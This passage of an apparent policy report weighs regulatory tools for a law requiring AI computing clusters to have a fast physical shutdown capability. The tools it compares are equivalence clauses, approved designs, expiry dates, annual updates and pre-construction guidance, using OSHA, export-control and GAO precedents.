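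A shutdown law that cites a standard should therefore require regular reviews of that standard, as Lord Clement-Jones's amendment would have done. OSHA has no comparable duty to keep its references current.

### Equivalence clauses

An equivalence clause can keep a rule workable after the standard it cites goes out of date. OSHA's general rule on eye protection allows goggles and face shields that meet the 1989, 2003 or 2010 edition of the industry standard, or any other device that an employer can show is at least as effective. Employers can therefore buy goggles made to a newer edition without waiting for OSHA to update the rule. A separate rule for paper mills still cites the 1968 edition.

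The clause has held up well and takes little of the regulator's time, because the employer must make the comparison and OSHA needs to examine it only in a dispute. Laboratories can test whether two pairs of goggles resist the same impact. The American rule on boron injection in reactors works for a similar reason.

A shutdown rule could define an alternative design as equivalent if it stops every accelerator within the same time, has no higher probability of failure on demand, and works without the cluster's management software. The regulator could check the first condition with a trial and the third with an inspection, but would spend most of its time on the second because a new design has no record of failures to count.

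### Approved designs

OSHA's rule on fire exits treats the exit provisions of the NFPA's Life Safety Code as an approved design, so an employer who follows them counts as complying with OSHA's own requirements. OSHA's *Standards Improvement Project-Phase III* (2011) updated the rule to a newer edition of that code and added a second code that employers could choose instead. Architects already knew both codes, so they had little to learn.

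OSHA made the change as part of a larger package, so it is hard to work out how much staff time this change alone took. New Zealand's building code is a better example of how long a mistake can last, because officials took about six years to reverse their approval of untreated timber for most outside walls.

Any approval of a shutdown design should include a procedure for withdrawing it. Faults found in trials at one site could trigger a review of every cluster with the same design. The approval could also protect operators from fines for having followed the design, but they would still have to fix known defects.

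### Expiry dates

A legislator can also put an end date on a rule, hoping to force a review. The Export Administration Act, which governed American exports of technology with military uses, had such a date and lapsed in 2001. The president kept the controls in force by declaring a national emergency. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) were still discussing whether Congress would renew the act. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018.

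Legislators took 17 years to settle the matter, so the expiry date did not produce a timely review. The emergency declaration at least prevented a gap in the controls. A shutdown rule might not have a similar fallback, and an operator could lawfully remove the required equipment the day after the rule lapsed. It would be safer to let an approved design expire for new clusters while the underlying duty to stop remained in force.

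### Annual updating

Frequent updates to US export controls on computers raised the performance threshold almost sevenfold in little more than a year. Exporters needed a license to send computers above the threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, to certain countries. GAO's *Export Controls* gives the threshold in late 2000 as 28,000. By January 2002, the president was raising it from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002).

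The government's analysis was weaker because it moved quickly. GAO wanted more thorough justification for the 2002 change, and some members of Congress complained that they hadn't received a clear assessment of its effect on national security.

The threshold also measured the wrong thing. GAO had called the system ineffective in 2000 because buyers could link uncontrolled computers and reach 70,000 operations on the same scale. Raising the figure for a single machine could not fix that. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) records that the government eventually adopted a different unit. Regulators may similarly find it much easier to change a stopping time from ten minutes to five than to notice that "cluster" no longer describes how companies train their models.

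The US House bill H.R. 9917 would require new shutdown rules within 90 days of enactment and then every year. All 58 of OSHA's standards took at least 15 months to issue. If each annual revision took 13 months, like the trucking rules, it would be unfinished when the next was due. The Secretary of Homeland Security could comply by reissuing the same text each year, but the rules would still go out of date.

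The rules may also take effect some time after they are published, because major federal rules normally have a 60-day waiting period. GAO's *Agencies and Congress Could Improve Implementation of 60-Day Delay for Major Rules* (2026) found, however, that 119 of 462 such rules had effective dates inconsistent with that period. If the first shutdown rule counted as major and came out on day 90, companies would have to comply from about day 150, and would then wait one month for the voluntary standards instead of three.

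Regular review is still worth having. Environmental officials told GAO that a legal duty to review air pollution standards regularly had helped them set new ones. A review every three years, with power to correct a serious error sooner, might be more realistic than a full rewrite every year. The regulator could update numerical limits more often than requirements that affect the wiring.

### Guidance before construction

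Avoiding fixed designs altogether also has a drawback, because a builder has to choose equipment long before any regulator can measure how quickly the cluster shuts down. With waits of two and a half years for transformers, a company planning to open a data center in mid-2029 would have to order them around the end of 2026. An outcome-based rule would specify how fast the cluster had to stop, but the company would not know from the rule whether a particular set of breakers would satisfy an inspector.

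Engineering decisions about power are already delaying projects. Joulent, which is developing a 2.67-gigawatt AI campus in West Texas with Chevron, told Malik that it had allowed extra time for engineering and would begin delivering power in 2028 instead of 2027. Its chief executive, Chris James, advised developers to consider before construction how the computers, batteries, controls and grid connection affect one another. A shutdown system connects to all of these, so an unclear rule could add to delays or lead builders to put off planning for shutdown.

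The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing at least one approved design with the target. It could also review a builder's plans before the builder ordered equipment, and promise not to require different breakers for ten years as long as the finished cluster passed its trials. That period would cover several generations of racks. If the operator switched to racks with large batteries, the cluster would need a new trial, because the original breakers might no longer stop it.
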